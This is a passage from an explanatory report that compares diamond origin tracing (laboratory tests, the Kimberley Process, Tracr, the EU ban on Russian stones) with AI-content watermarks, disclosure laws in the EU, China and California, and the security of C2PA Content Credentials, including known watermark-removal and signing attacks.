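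As an exception for plain text, a signatory may limit its watermark detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and other verified experts, because the results can be unreliable and might mislead the public. Students and others most likely to be accused of using AI may therefore be unable to run the test themselves.

Open access also raises a security concern. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that attackers can use a public detector to learn whether their attempts to defeat a watermark are working. They want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone. Under the code, companies should maintain good cybersecurity but must still provide public access whenever the public may see the content. Public access will probably shorten the useful life of some watermarks,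 but it seems the better choice for images and audio because a mark that only its maker can read does little to help a person looking at a suspicious video.

### Ordinary editing and deliberate removal

Good image watermarks survive a lot of ordinary handling. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez and colleagues cropped marked images to a tenth of their original area and still detected more than 90% of them, at a false-alarm rate below one in a million. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer's group had people thoroughly paraphrase marked text. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Both teams were testing their own methods. Young and colleagues consider text watermarks too fragile for many uses, because paraphrasing weakens all of them and short passages hold too little signal.

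People can often remove a watermark. They can also add a convincing imitation to material that the AI system did not produce. Young and colleagues call these "reversal" attacks because they make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic.

Diamond forgers engrave mined stones' report numbers on lab-grown ones, but nobody gains by engraving "LABORATORY-GROWN" on a mined diamond, since that would only lower its price. A politician filmed taking a bribe, however, would benefit if the genuine video carried an AI watermark. Real images can also be marked as AI-generated without any forgery. If someone uses an AI tool to retouch one corner of a photograph, the tool may add a valid mark even though almost all of the picture came from the camera. Young and colleagues suggest that verification sites show which parts of the image were edited.

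Hanlin Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, no amount of engineering can produce a "strong" watermark, meaning one that nobody with realistic computing power can erase without noticeably spoiling the content. The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether an altered version is still a good response to the original request. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that a manageable number of these changes can lead from any good response to practically any other.

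In the proof, an attacker makes a small random change to a watermarked essay, keeps the change if the essay is still good, and repeats. Eventually the essay is close to a random draw from all the good essays on that subject, whatever the original text. A usable detector must rarely flag essays written without the watermark, so it will rarely flag this one. The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, and the attacker needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the one that wrote the essay. Zhang's team tried the approach on three text watermarks and removed all of them with only a minor loss of quality.

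Both assumptions are reasonable for an essay, which can be good in many ways. They are less convincing for a task with few correct answers, although such answers have little room for a watermark anyway. Judging quality also gets easier as AI models improve, which strengthens the result over time. But the theorem concerns what a determined attacker can eventually do, and most people who share AI images aren't attackers. They crop the picture and post it, and a watermark that survives this will identify a great deal of synthetic content.

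Susser and colleagues go further and argue that watermarks should be used to estimate how much content is AI-generated, not to judge single items. They compare this to testing wastewater, which shows how far a disease has spread in a town without diagnosing anyone. One of their examples is a music streaming service. If the service finds marks in 12% of new tracks and knows that 80% of marks survive its processing, it can estimate that about 15% of new tracks came from generators that use the mark. It could use this estimate to make decisions about royalties or recommendations even if some uploaders strip their marks, although the estimate would miss tracks from generators that never add one. The approach would not help a bank clerk decide whether a single phone call is genuine.

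### Models that users run themselves

Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. The software around a model usually adds the watermark in a separate step, which a user running a private copy can leave out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that a capable model can now run on consumer hardware with no cloud account and no record on the developer's side. Users can also retrain it cheaply. Meta reported in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times, and a later watermarking rule cannot change the copies they kept.

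A developer can instead build the watermark into the model's weights. The Stable Signature does this by retraining the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels, so that every picture comes out marked without a separate step. A user can still weaken or erase such a mark by training the model further. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the European code suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in their weights. The final version only encourages developers to add watermarks at the model level.

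California has targeted the distribution of generative models. From January 1, 2027, websites that offer them for download may not knowingly provide any that omit the disclosures state law requires. This could make such models harder to find, but it doesn't affect copies already on people's computers.

Someone running a private copy of an image model can leave out the watermark, and a diamond grower can skip the engraving just as easily. The diamond still carries its growth pattern, but the only evidence left in the image file is whatever an AI detector can find.

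### Three laws at the end of 2026

The European Union, China and California all require some marking of AI-generated content, but they place the duties on different people.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 50 | Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content | AI Transparency Act (SB 942, amended by AB 853) |
| Who must add a hidden mark | Providers of generative AI systems | Online services that generate content | Makers of publicly available systems with over 1 million monthly users |
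| Content covered | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video |
| Visible or audible label | Professional users, on deepfakes and some published text | Services, where content could mislead the public; people who post it must also declare it | Makers must offer users the option |
| In force from | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026, for marking by older systems | September 1, 2025 | August 2, 2026 |
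| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Set by other laws | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

**European Union.** Article 50 of the AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system from the deployer, the person or organization that uses it. The provider must mark the system's output as AI-generated in a machine-readable way. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists exclusions that include source code, very short character strings and output that only other machines will process. Tools that only assist with standard editing are also exempt. The amended article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, also exempts systems that don't substantially alter the user's input.

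The deployer has to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. People must be able to see or hear the notice without special tools, so a hidden watermark isn't enough. Films, satire and other evidently creative works need only a disclosure that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment of them. Someone who posts a deepfake purely as a private individual has no duty under the Act, so it leaves out many of the people who make deepfakes.

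Deployers must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless someone with relevant knowledge has examined its substance and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. Running a spell-checker doesn't count. A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by a chatbot without a label, as long as an editor has properly checked it.

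The dates changed shortly before the article took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output. Deployers got no extension and have had to label deepfakes since August 2. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

The code of practice is voluntary, but it turns the article's general wording into specific steps. Signatories normally add two marks to images, audio and video: digitally signed metadata, which records that AI made or altered the file, and a hidden watermark that remains if someone strips the metadata. Plain text has nowhere to keep metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and signatories have to add one to any text longer than 200 tokens. In the green-word example above, an unedited text of that length would just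 clear a threshold of 4, but not after moderate editing. According to the code, watermarks in text this short may be less reliable.

**China.** The Chinese measures rely more on visible labels. A chatbot's text, a cloned voice or a generated face must carry a notice if it could confuse the public, and files must also contain metadata identifying the service that made them. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms check what users post. If the metadata shows that AI made a file, the platform labels it as generated. If only the user says so, the platform labels it as possibly generated, and if the platform only finds signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected. This resembles the diamond trade's practice of referring a stone for further testing instead of declaring it lab-grown, except that usually no laboratory examines the file.

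A user may ask a Chinese service for a copy without the visible label. The service can agree after explaining that the user is now responsible for labeling, and it must keep a record for at least six months. The measures forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging labels. They set no fines and leave penalties to existing laws.

California's law covers only large systems and doesn't apply to text. For images, audio and video, the hidden disclosure must include the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique number. Companies must provide a free tool that can detect this disclosure. A company that licenses its system to others must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the marking. The law exempts products that offer only games, television, films and similar material not made by users. It was originally due to take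 effect on January 1, 2026, but the 2025 amendment delayed it until August 2026.

The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove "to the extent that it is technically feasible," and Article 50 has a similar qualification. These qualifications matter because, given the theorem about strong watermarks, no company could comply with a flat requirement for a mark that nobody can remove. Many proposals did not include such details. Fábrega and colleagues studied 43 American and European bills and laws up to January 2025, of which only seven had passed. Six did not define artificial intelligence.

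### Signatures, and what campaigns disclosed

Nobody can yet say how well companies are following Article 50, because older systems, which include most of the popular ones, came under the marking rule only on December 2. The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's section on providers by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models. The list doesn't include Midjourney, xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which must still obey the law for any system they offer in the EU but have to show some other way that they comply. Signatories have promised to follow the code, but signing doesn't show that they do. When Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025, before the rule applied, only a minority marked their images adequately.

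Figures on disclosure by the people who use AI are worse. By October 11, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% didn't disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). The true share may be higher, because the project can't count undisclosed videos that nobody has recognized as AI-made.

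The 70% figure is better read as a measure of how often campaigns disclose AI use when they have little to gain from it than as the share of videos that broke a law. No federal statute requires a general AI disclosure in American campaign ads. State rules mostly concern deceptive depictions of candidates, whereas some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage. California's Act would not have forced a label either, since it requires the AI company to offer a visible notice but lets the user decline it.

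American newspapers also rarely disclose AI use. The 2025 study that compared Pangram and GPTZero on newspaper articles manually checked 100 articles that Pangram had flagged and found that five disclosed AI use. False flags could explain some of the other 95, but not nearly all of them. Under the European rule, most of these papers could probably omit a disclosure too, provided their editors had actually reviewed the text.

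### What a missing mark proves

Honest growers engrave many of their larger diamonds, but a careful dealer doesn't assume an unengraved stone was mined. An inscription saves time, and a laboratory can test stones without one.

A missing watermark is more informative when a larger share of AI-generated media carries one. Suppose 30 of every 100 images on a website are AI-generated and 24 of those 30 carry a readable watermark. Of the 76 images without one, 6 are AI-generated, or about 8%, well below the original 30%. If only 3 of the 30 carry a watermark, 27 of the 97 unmarked images are AI-generated, or about 28%, which is close to the original share.

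Averages like these don't apply to someone who wants to deceive. Someone who fakes a photograph of a dented car for an insurance claim can choose a generator that adds no mark, so the insurer learns almost nothing from finding no mark. Like the diamond dealer, the insurer needs a second test. The best AI detectors can serve as one for long, unedited text, but they are much weaker on images that have circulated online. According to the European code, detection without marks is not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

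The presence of a mark is much better evidence than its absence, at least when imitation is unlikely. A strong SynthID signal in an image makes it very probable that a system using SynthID produced or edited it. Schools, publishers and platforms can use such signals to catch careless or honest users, who may well be the majority. Watermark detectors don't give comparable help to a photographer accused of faking a picture, because they can't confirm that a camera took it. Susser and colleagues observe that a missing record would become suspicious only if people also attached records to authentic content.

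## Tracing a diamond to its mine

A laboratory can show that a diamond is natural, but no routine test of a polished stone can identify the country or mine it came from. The diamond trade has to rely on records for that, much as an editor does with a suspect essay.

### Why the stone doesn't reveal its mine

Laboratories have traced rubies and sapphires to their mines with reasonable success. Those gems form in the earth's crust, where rock chemistry varies widely. Diamonds form much deeper. According to *Methods and Challenges of Establishing the Geographic Origin of Diamonds* (Smith, Smit and Shirey, 2022), most grew in rocks made of the same four minerals, under similar conditions, beneath several continents. Stones from distant mines can therefore be nearly alike. Stones from the same mine can also differ greatly, because one eruption may carry up diamonds that formed at different times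 in different rocks. The amount of nitrogen can vary tenfold even within a single crystal.

Rarer elements might still distinguish one mine from another, but gem diamonds often contain only a few parts per trillion of them. To measure such traces properly, a laboratory has to burn a pit about half a millimeter wide into the stone, which can take four hours or more. Smith and colleagues list only 68 gem diamonds that researchers had measured this way. The averages sometimes differed between mines, but the measurements of individual stones overlapped considerably, and a more sensitive instrument wouldn't remove that overlap.

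A Texas company, Materialytics, reports much better results with a faster method. In *Diamonds Certify Themselves*, McManus, McMillan and colleagues (2020) fired a laser at sets of about 30 rough diamonds from each of 12 places, along with two sets of lab-grown stones, and recorded the light from the vaporized material. Software then matched each recording to the most similar set. The average success rate was 98.5%.

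That rate counts every correct "not from this mine" as a success. With 14 sets of equal size, a program that always gave that answer would be right 93% of the time. The lowest rate for any set was 95.8%, or about 130 errors for a set with only about 225 recordings. The researchers held back one recording at a time for testing, but each stone supplied several, so the software had usually been trained on others from the same stone. A second analysis used one averaged recording per stone, but the paper reports its result both as 316 correct out of 320 (98.8%) and as 95.8%.

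The study included no polished mined diamonds. Smith and colleagues suspect that the laser partly measured foreign material on the surface of the rough stones, which cutting would remove. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Materialytics developed the laser method and GIA, where Smith works, sells origin reports based on records. But the evidence that diamonds from different mines have overlapping characteristics comes from many research groups, and nobody has shown that the laser method works on a polished stone of unknown origin.

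Another method may be useful earlier in the trade. JCK's *The Origin of Diamonds Can Be Fingerprinted, Study Shows* reports that researchers identified the sources of three parcels of rough diamonds. Their technique needs a parcel from a single place, preferably with at least 50 stones, and doesn't work on individual or polished diamonds.

### The Kimberley Process

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to pay for their wars. Governments responded in 2003 with the Kimberley Process, a certification system for rough diamonds. It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026).

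An exporter takes rough diamonds to a government office, which seals them in a tamper-resistant package and issues a certificate that the parcel is free of conflict diamonds. Officials in the importing country check the package and the certificate. Countries in the system may trade rough diamonds only with one another, so a country outside it loses most of its legal market. Governments also report how much their countries mine, import and export. These figures can reveal when a country exports far more than its mines could produce.

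The certificate accompanies the diamonds only as far as the cutter. After that, the trade relies on its own warranty program, in which each seller states on the invoice that the diamonds come from legitimate sources. The statement doesn't have to name the mine, and sellers may base it on a written guarantee from their own supplier, so a shop's warranty can rest on a long series of such guarantees.

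Smugglers can get around the certification system in two ways. They can carry rough stones across a border and declare them as local production, for which they may receive a genuine certificate. After the Kimberley Process suspended exports from the Central African Republic in 2013, United Nations investigators estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats out of the country by late 2014. McManus and colleagues describe the second route, which is to take uncertified stones straight to a cutting factory, because the trade treats a diamond as conflict-free once it has been cut. They add that some governments can't run the necessary controls and that the value of the stones encourages corruption.

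Dealers sort rough diamonds by size, shape and quality, and commonly combine similar stones from different mines. This is legal, but it loses information about where each stone came from. The Kimberley Process allows "mixed origin" certificates for these parcels, and until March 2025 even the EU accepted some that named no mining country. A certificate that lists Botswana, Angola and Canada still doesn't show which stone came from which country.

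The narrow definition of a conflict diamond is a separate problem because it limits what even an accurate certificate can establish. The definition covers only rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments, and leaves out violence by governments. Russia mined 31.5 million carats in 2025, about 32% of the world's output, and EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026) notes that Russian diamonds still enter the market with Kimberley certificates.

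Kimberley Process participants again failed to widen the definition of conflict diamonds at their meeting in New Delhi, which ended on December 4, 2026. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the main dispute is over whether to include state actors. Decisions require consensus, so a few governments can block a change that most others want.

India, which chaired the meeting, defended the system as an important example of cooperation between governments, industry and civil society. IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026) gives no figures on how many conflict diamonds the system has kept out. But its defenders can reasonably argue that almost every country that mines or cuts diamonds takes part, and that a rule condemning governments' own conduct might drive some of them out. The World Diamond Council,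 which represents the industry, wants to keep the system and broaden the definition of conflict diamonds.

### Recording each stone

Newer systems try to follow individual diamonds. De Beers mines in Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Canada and sells the stones in mixed boxes. According to JCK, the company now scans stones before and after mixing them, and software matches the two scans. De Beers can then state the country of origin of each stone in a mixed box.

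De Beers keeps this information on Tracr, a blockchain platform it has been developing since 2018. A blockchain is a shared digital ledger designed to make old entries very hard to change. Companies add to the stone's entry as it moves through the trade, and GIA can print the stone's origin on its grading report.

Cutting is the hardest stage to record, because it destroys the shape of the rough stone and may turn one crystal into several gems. But a polished diamond has to fit inside the rough it came from, and any inclusions that remain keep their positions relative to one another. GIA uses physical features and spectra to match polished stones to their rough for its origin reports. National Jeweler's *GIA Now Issuing Country of Origin Reports for Diamonds* (2019) explains that a company first submits the rough in a sealed packet with Kimberley paperwork, then sends in the polished stone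 for comparison. A cheaper GIA service relies on invoices and other documents from manufacturers it has vetted, so it depends much more on their honesty.

GIA (2026) announced in May that Tracr had registered more than five million rough diamonds, representing about two-thirds of De Beers's production by value. De Beers now registers all its new stones of one carat or more. The company produced 21.7 million carats in 2025, about 22% of the world's output, according to DCLA, an Australian laboratory. Large stones are worth more per carat, so Tracr's share of De Beers's output is probably lower by weight than by value. If so, Tracr covers less than 15% of the diamonds mined worldwide by weight. Other producers have their own systems, but most small stones probably won't get individual records soon, for the same reason that few of them get grading reports.

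GIA also agreed to buy 30% of Tracr, which De Beers wants to turn into an independent platform for the whole industry. Rival miners may trust it more if De Beers owns less of it. But Smith and colleagues argued that parties that don't sell diamonds should do the verification, and De Beers is still a major owner.

### The ban on Russian diamonds

The EU banned direct imports of diamonds from Russia on January 1, 2024, as part of a plan agreed by the G7 group of wealthy democracies. In March it extended the ban to Russian stones of one carat or more cut in other countries, and in September it lowered the threshold to half a carat. Indian workshops cut more than 90% of the world's diamonds, so customs officers needed to know where a polished stone had been before it reached India.

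The original plan depended on the new tracing systems. The European Commission (2023) described a G7 ledger that would take information about each diamond from approved systems and issue a certificate. Importers would have had to use it from September 2024.

Much of the trade objected. African producers, including Botswana and Angola, opposed sending their rough diamonds through Antwerp for certification because the detour would take time, cost money, and give a European office control over their exports. Indian manufacturers worried about the burden on small workshops, and Antwerp dealers complained of delays at the border. The American jewelers' association, quoted in National Jeweler, also asked for "fair, realistic, and manageable systems."

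The EU postponed the deadline to March 2025 and then to January 2026. Two weeks before that date, the European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) explained that countries still hadn't agreed on common evidence requirements. It replaced the certificate for polished stones with a signed "Due Diligence Statement on Diamond Origin." According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the EU wrote this change into its sanctions law in April 2026.

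Importers now declare that their stones aren't Russian and that they took reasonable steps to check. The *EU Import Guidelines* (2025) from AWDC, Antwerp's diamond trade body, call this a "best effort" obligation rather than an obligation to achieve a result. Importers can support the declaration with invoices, Kimberley certificates, shipping papers and grading reports. Records from a tracing system are optional. An AWDC spokesperson told JCK that the new standard was higher than the previous one, under which importers only attested that they weren't buying Russian stones. The new standard is still much weaker than the 2023 plan. AWDC's *UPDATE Spotchecks by the FPS Economy on imports of polished diamonds* reports that Belgian officials have made random checks on polished imports since May 4, 2026.

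The controls on rough diamonds are stricter. Nearly all the EU's rough imports go through Antwerp, where a government office inspects stones of half a carat or more and issues a numbered certificate. Since March 2025, the Kimberley certificate for a mixed parcel has had to list every mining country.

The ban still has large exceptions. It doesn't cover smaller stones cut outside Russia, and as of December 2025 the EU had set no date for banning jewelry made elsewhere with Russian diamonds. For example, importing a loose one-carat Russian diamond is illegal even if an Indian company polished it, but importing the same diamond in a ring made in India could be legal.

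Kommersant's *Finance Ministry Expects Polished Diamonds to Cost More in G7 Countries* (2026, in Russian) reported that Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, said in November 2026 that he couldn't imagine how anyone could check every diamond. His government is under sanctions, so he has an interest in saying so, but the EU has in effect conceded the point for polished stones by asking for reasonable effort instead of proof.

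### False entries, swaps and missing papers

A custody record is reliable only if its first entry is true. If a mine employee registers a smuggled stone as local production, later scans will correctly match the stone to its record, but the record will give a false origin. A blockchain makes the entry harder to alter later but doesn't prevent someone from lying at the start. Inspectors can compare a mine's registrations with what it could plausibly produce, but a few extra stones wouldn't stand out.

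Someone could swap a diamond for another each time it changes hands. If it changes hands eight times with a 1% chance of a swap each time, the chance that the papers still belong to the stone is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Matching the polished diamond directly to a scan of the rough avoids most of this risk, because the buyer no longer has to trust everyone in between. An invoice can't be used for this check because its description may fit thousands of similar stones.

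Nobody can measure how often these records are wrong. The makers of a screening machine can test it on diamonds of known origin, but an inspector who suspects that a polished stone is Russian has no decisive test to check the paperwork against. Investigators may uncover some false declarations through a forged invoice or an informer, but a false declaration with consistent papers will be counted as a legal import.

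Stricter rules would shut out legitimate stones. If all of De Beers's 2025 production had reliable records and no other diamonds did, a country that refused every unrecorded stone would keep out all 31.5 million carats of Russian production, but also about 45 million from elsewhere. Nearly 60% of the diamonds it turned away would be legitimate.

People who dig for diamonds with hand tools would have particular trouble proving where their stones came from. They often sell to local dealers and have no scanner at the pit, so their stones may enter the trade without any record of their origin. Large mining companies can spread the cost of a tracing system over millions of stones and may gain a commercial advantage when buyers require one.

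Older diamonds pose a similar problem, because nobody can scan the rough of a stone cut decades ago. The EU exempts stones that were outside Russia before the relevant ban began, even if they are Russian or of unknown origin, but importers need evidence of where the stones were at the time. The United States has a comparable exemption, which it extended in August 2026 until September 1, 2027, according to IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027*. These exemptions protect owners who kept dated papers, but they also give dealers with newer Russian stones a reason to forge such papers.

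## Signed records of how an image or recording was made

A diamond's custody record begins when someone registers the stone at the mine. A digital camera can start a photograph's record itself, moments after taking the picture, and editing programs can add to it later. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The public name for the records is Content Credentials. AI companies use the same format to declare that a file is synthetic.

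### One photograph, from the camera to the reader

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model and the date. C2PA's guidance for developers requires the record to show whether the device created the file or opened an existing one, and what kind of source the file came from.

The camera then computes a hash of the picture, a short number that depends on every bit of the data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. At a common length of 256 bits, the chance that a given different picture has the same hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

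Next, the camera uses a private key, a secret number stored in the camera, to sign the assertions and the hash together. Only this key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if the signed data have changed. The assertions, hash and signature make up the manifest, which the camera attaches to the image file.

A forger can generate a pair of keys too, so the reader needs to know whose key made the signature. A certificate links the public key to its owner, such as a camera maker, and is signed by an organization called a certificate authority. Websites have used the same system for decades. C2PA (2025) describes its own list of trusted authorities. Goedecke, a software engineer, counted only 26 certificates on that list.

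Back at the office, the photographer crops and brightens the picture. The pixels no longer match the camera's hash, so the editing program writes a second manifest. This one lists the edits, includes the camera's manifest as the source file's history, and contains a new hash, which the program signs with its own key. The newspaper's website then shrinks the picture for phones. That changes the data again, so the newspaper's software has to add a third manifest. If any program along the way doesn't support the standard, the published file has either no record or one that no longer matches.

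A reader can open the published picture in a validator, a website or program that checks manifests. The validator recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the newest manifest, confirms the signature, and checks that the certificate leads back to the trusted list. If all three checks succeed, the reader sees the picture's history, from the camera through the crop to the newspaper.

The reader can't repeat the hash check for the earlier steps, because that requires the original file. The validator can confirm that a camera signed the first manifest, but the reader has to trust that the editing program attached it to the right picture. A diamond buyer has the same problem when invoices are the evidence for a polished stone's origin and nobody has compared the stone with a scan of the rough diamond. The newspaper can solve the problem for its pictures by keeping the camera's original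 file, so that the earlier hash check can be repeated.

### What a valid record proves

A valid result shows that the protected part of the file hasn't changed since the last signature, and that a key on the trusted list made that signature. In one respect this is better than a diamond report. Forgers have paired lab-grown stones with genuine reports that list nearly the same weight and color, but even a nearly identical picture has a different hash and would fail the check.

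The result doesn't prove that the assertions are true. The photographer may have paid someone to wade through the flood, or set the camera's clock to the wrong day. A program can also leave out something important. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) watermarked 500 AI-generated images as synthetic, then signed them with manifests that mentioned only ordinary editing. Each image's manifest and watermark contradicted each other, but both passed their own checks.

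Comparing the two signals exposed the contradiction, and the team's combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly. That score is limited evidence, because all the images came from the same 500 originals and the team had added the watermarks itself. The researchers also signed with a certificate they had made themselves, which a validator that enforces the trusted list should reject. Still, the combined check is simple, and Nemecek and colleagues knew of no verification service that used one.

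### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Anyone can delete a manifest, so companies often use a watermark as a backup. They can also store a fingerprint, a looser kind of hash that stays the same after small changes, and search for similar files later. Young and colleagues, in a study for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, worked out what a validator could establish from all three. The manifest check has three possible results, and the other two checks have five each. The team found that 60 of the 75 combinations could occur.

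Twenty of the 60 gave high confidence. In each, either the attached manifest validates or the watermark leads to a stored copy of the manifest whose hash matches the file. A fingerprint can't give high confidence because it shows only that two files are similar.

The second situation covers only files that have lost their manifest but whose picture data are intact. If a website has also recompressed the picture, as many do, the hash no longer matches even though the picture looks the same. The 20 combinations do not represent a third of the images online, and Young and colleagues expect most files to carry no usable record until C2PA is more common.

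They recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from the rest, and that forensic investigators also get access to the weaker evidence. This would prevent many misunderstandings, but it could also hide useful information. For example, a cropped deepfake's hash won't match, but if its watermark is still readable, that is good evidence that AI was involved.

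High confidence also depends on where the signing happens. The study assumed that an AI system created and signed the file in a secure data center, whose administrators want the service to work properly. But a camera or laptop may belong to the person who wants to cheat. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the private key, but it does much less to stop a tampered program from using the key to sign something false.

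Young and colleagues therefore conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence results. They want manufacturers to move signing into a secure enclave, a part of the chip isolated from the rest of the device. Modern phones are much better protected than ordinary computers. Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can also state the device's security level, though validators have no common way to show this to readers. Even the highest current level has failed. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) demonstrated this with an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app.

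An AI company can certify that an image is synthetic more securely than most cameras can certify that one is real. Diamond screening, by contrast, can confirm only that a stone is natural.

### Making real pictures look fake, and fake ones real

Signed records are vulnerable to the same "reversal" attacks as watermarks. An attacker can make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph, and the editing tool will accurately record that it used AI. A website that shortens this record to "AI-modified" then discredits the picture.

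An attacker can also try to pass off an AI image as a photograph by removing its marks and signing it with a certificate stolen from a real device. The validator can catch this only if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date.

Dates are easier to fake because most cameras store the time and place in unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. A picture of an old disaster can therefore appear to show a new one. Validators can avoid this problem by ignoring unsigned metadata. Young and colleagues worry that California's AI Transparency Act will push platforms to display it, because the law requires them to show origin data in any widely adopted format, and some of those formats have no signature.

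An attacker can also use an AI detector to discredit a real picture. The attacker generates a close imitation, has a detector correctly identify it as synthetic, and presents that result as if it applied to the original. The best defense is a signature made on the original before the dispute began.

### The 2026 security analysis

In April 2026, a team led by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), which it called the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. The team studied the specifications, the validators and the program that certifies products, and built a mathematical model of the protocol to look for possible attacks. It tested C2PA against the two security goals C2PA sets for itself and three more that the team considers essential.

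| Goal | Set by | Problem the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Detect changes to the record | C2PA | Validators may accept certificates that the issuer has revoked |
| Detect changes to the protected part of the file | C2PA | The same |
| Agree on when the signing took place | The researchers | Someone can replace the timestamp undetected |
| Give the same verdict in every validator | The researchers | Certified validators contradict one another |
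| Detect changes anywhere in the file | The researchers | The standard lets signers leave some parts unprotected |

Revocation is the most serious of these problems because it undermines all five goals. If someone steals a signing key, the issuer can revoke its certificate, but this protects readers only if their validators check whether it has been revoked. C2PA made this check optional for privacy reasons. The only method it allows, asking an online service about a particular certificate, can reveal what a reader is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer that validators download a complete list of revoked certificates, so that the issuer can't tell which one a reader is checking.

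Nikon's Z6 III camera shows what can happen without reliable checks. Nikon added C2PA to the camera through a software update in late August 2025. About a week later, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) reported that a reader, Adam Horshack, had found that the camera could sign pictures it should not have signed. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) described the flaw as a significant oversight in how Nikon had applied the standard. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image.

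Nikon suspended the service and revoked the camera's certificate in November. When Golaszewski's team checked the AI image months later, Adobe's validator still showed the signature as valid, while another certified validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Revocation can also harm honest photographers whose pictures depend on the same certificate. C2PA addresses this with trusted timestamps, in which an outside service signs the time when it received the signature. In principle, a validator can then reject only the pictures signed after a given date. But the camera's signature doesn't cover the timestamp, and Golaszewski's team found that someone could replace it without detection. According to *C2PA Adoption in 2026*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, most cameras that sign photographs don't include a trusted timestamp.

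Missing or unreliable timestamps also make it harder to keep records valid for long. Certificates expire, and a validator has to confirm that a file was signed before its certificate did. C2PA has promised that pictures signed with an unexpired certificate from its older list will always count as valid under the older rules. But an image from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. American law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

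Signatures leave parts of a file unprotected because a photographer may need to remove information such as the location before publishing. However, a validator may display this information as if the signature covered it. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning.

Supporters and critics of the standard disagree about what certification means. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the certification program to those for Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and describes it as confirming that products create, sign and read manifests correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues say the program relies mostly on what companies report about themselves and doesn't examine how their products work. Two certified products gave opposite results for the same Nikon image, which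 supports the critics' view.

C2PA never promised to meet three of the five goals, and one member of the team, Neal Krawetz, is a prominent critic of the standard. But the failures are concrete, and better rules could fix most of them. Version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of the team's suggestions. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns. The researchers call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That advice seems right when a signature has to settle a dispute on its own, but a newspaper that also knows the photographer and has the original file can use a signature as one more piece of evidence.

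### Who signs, and who keeps the record

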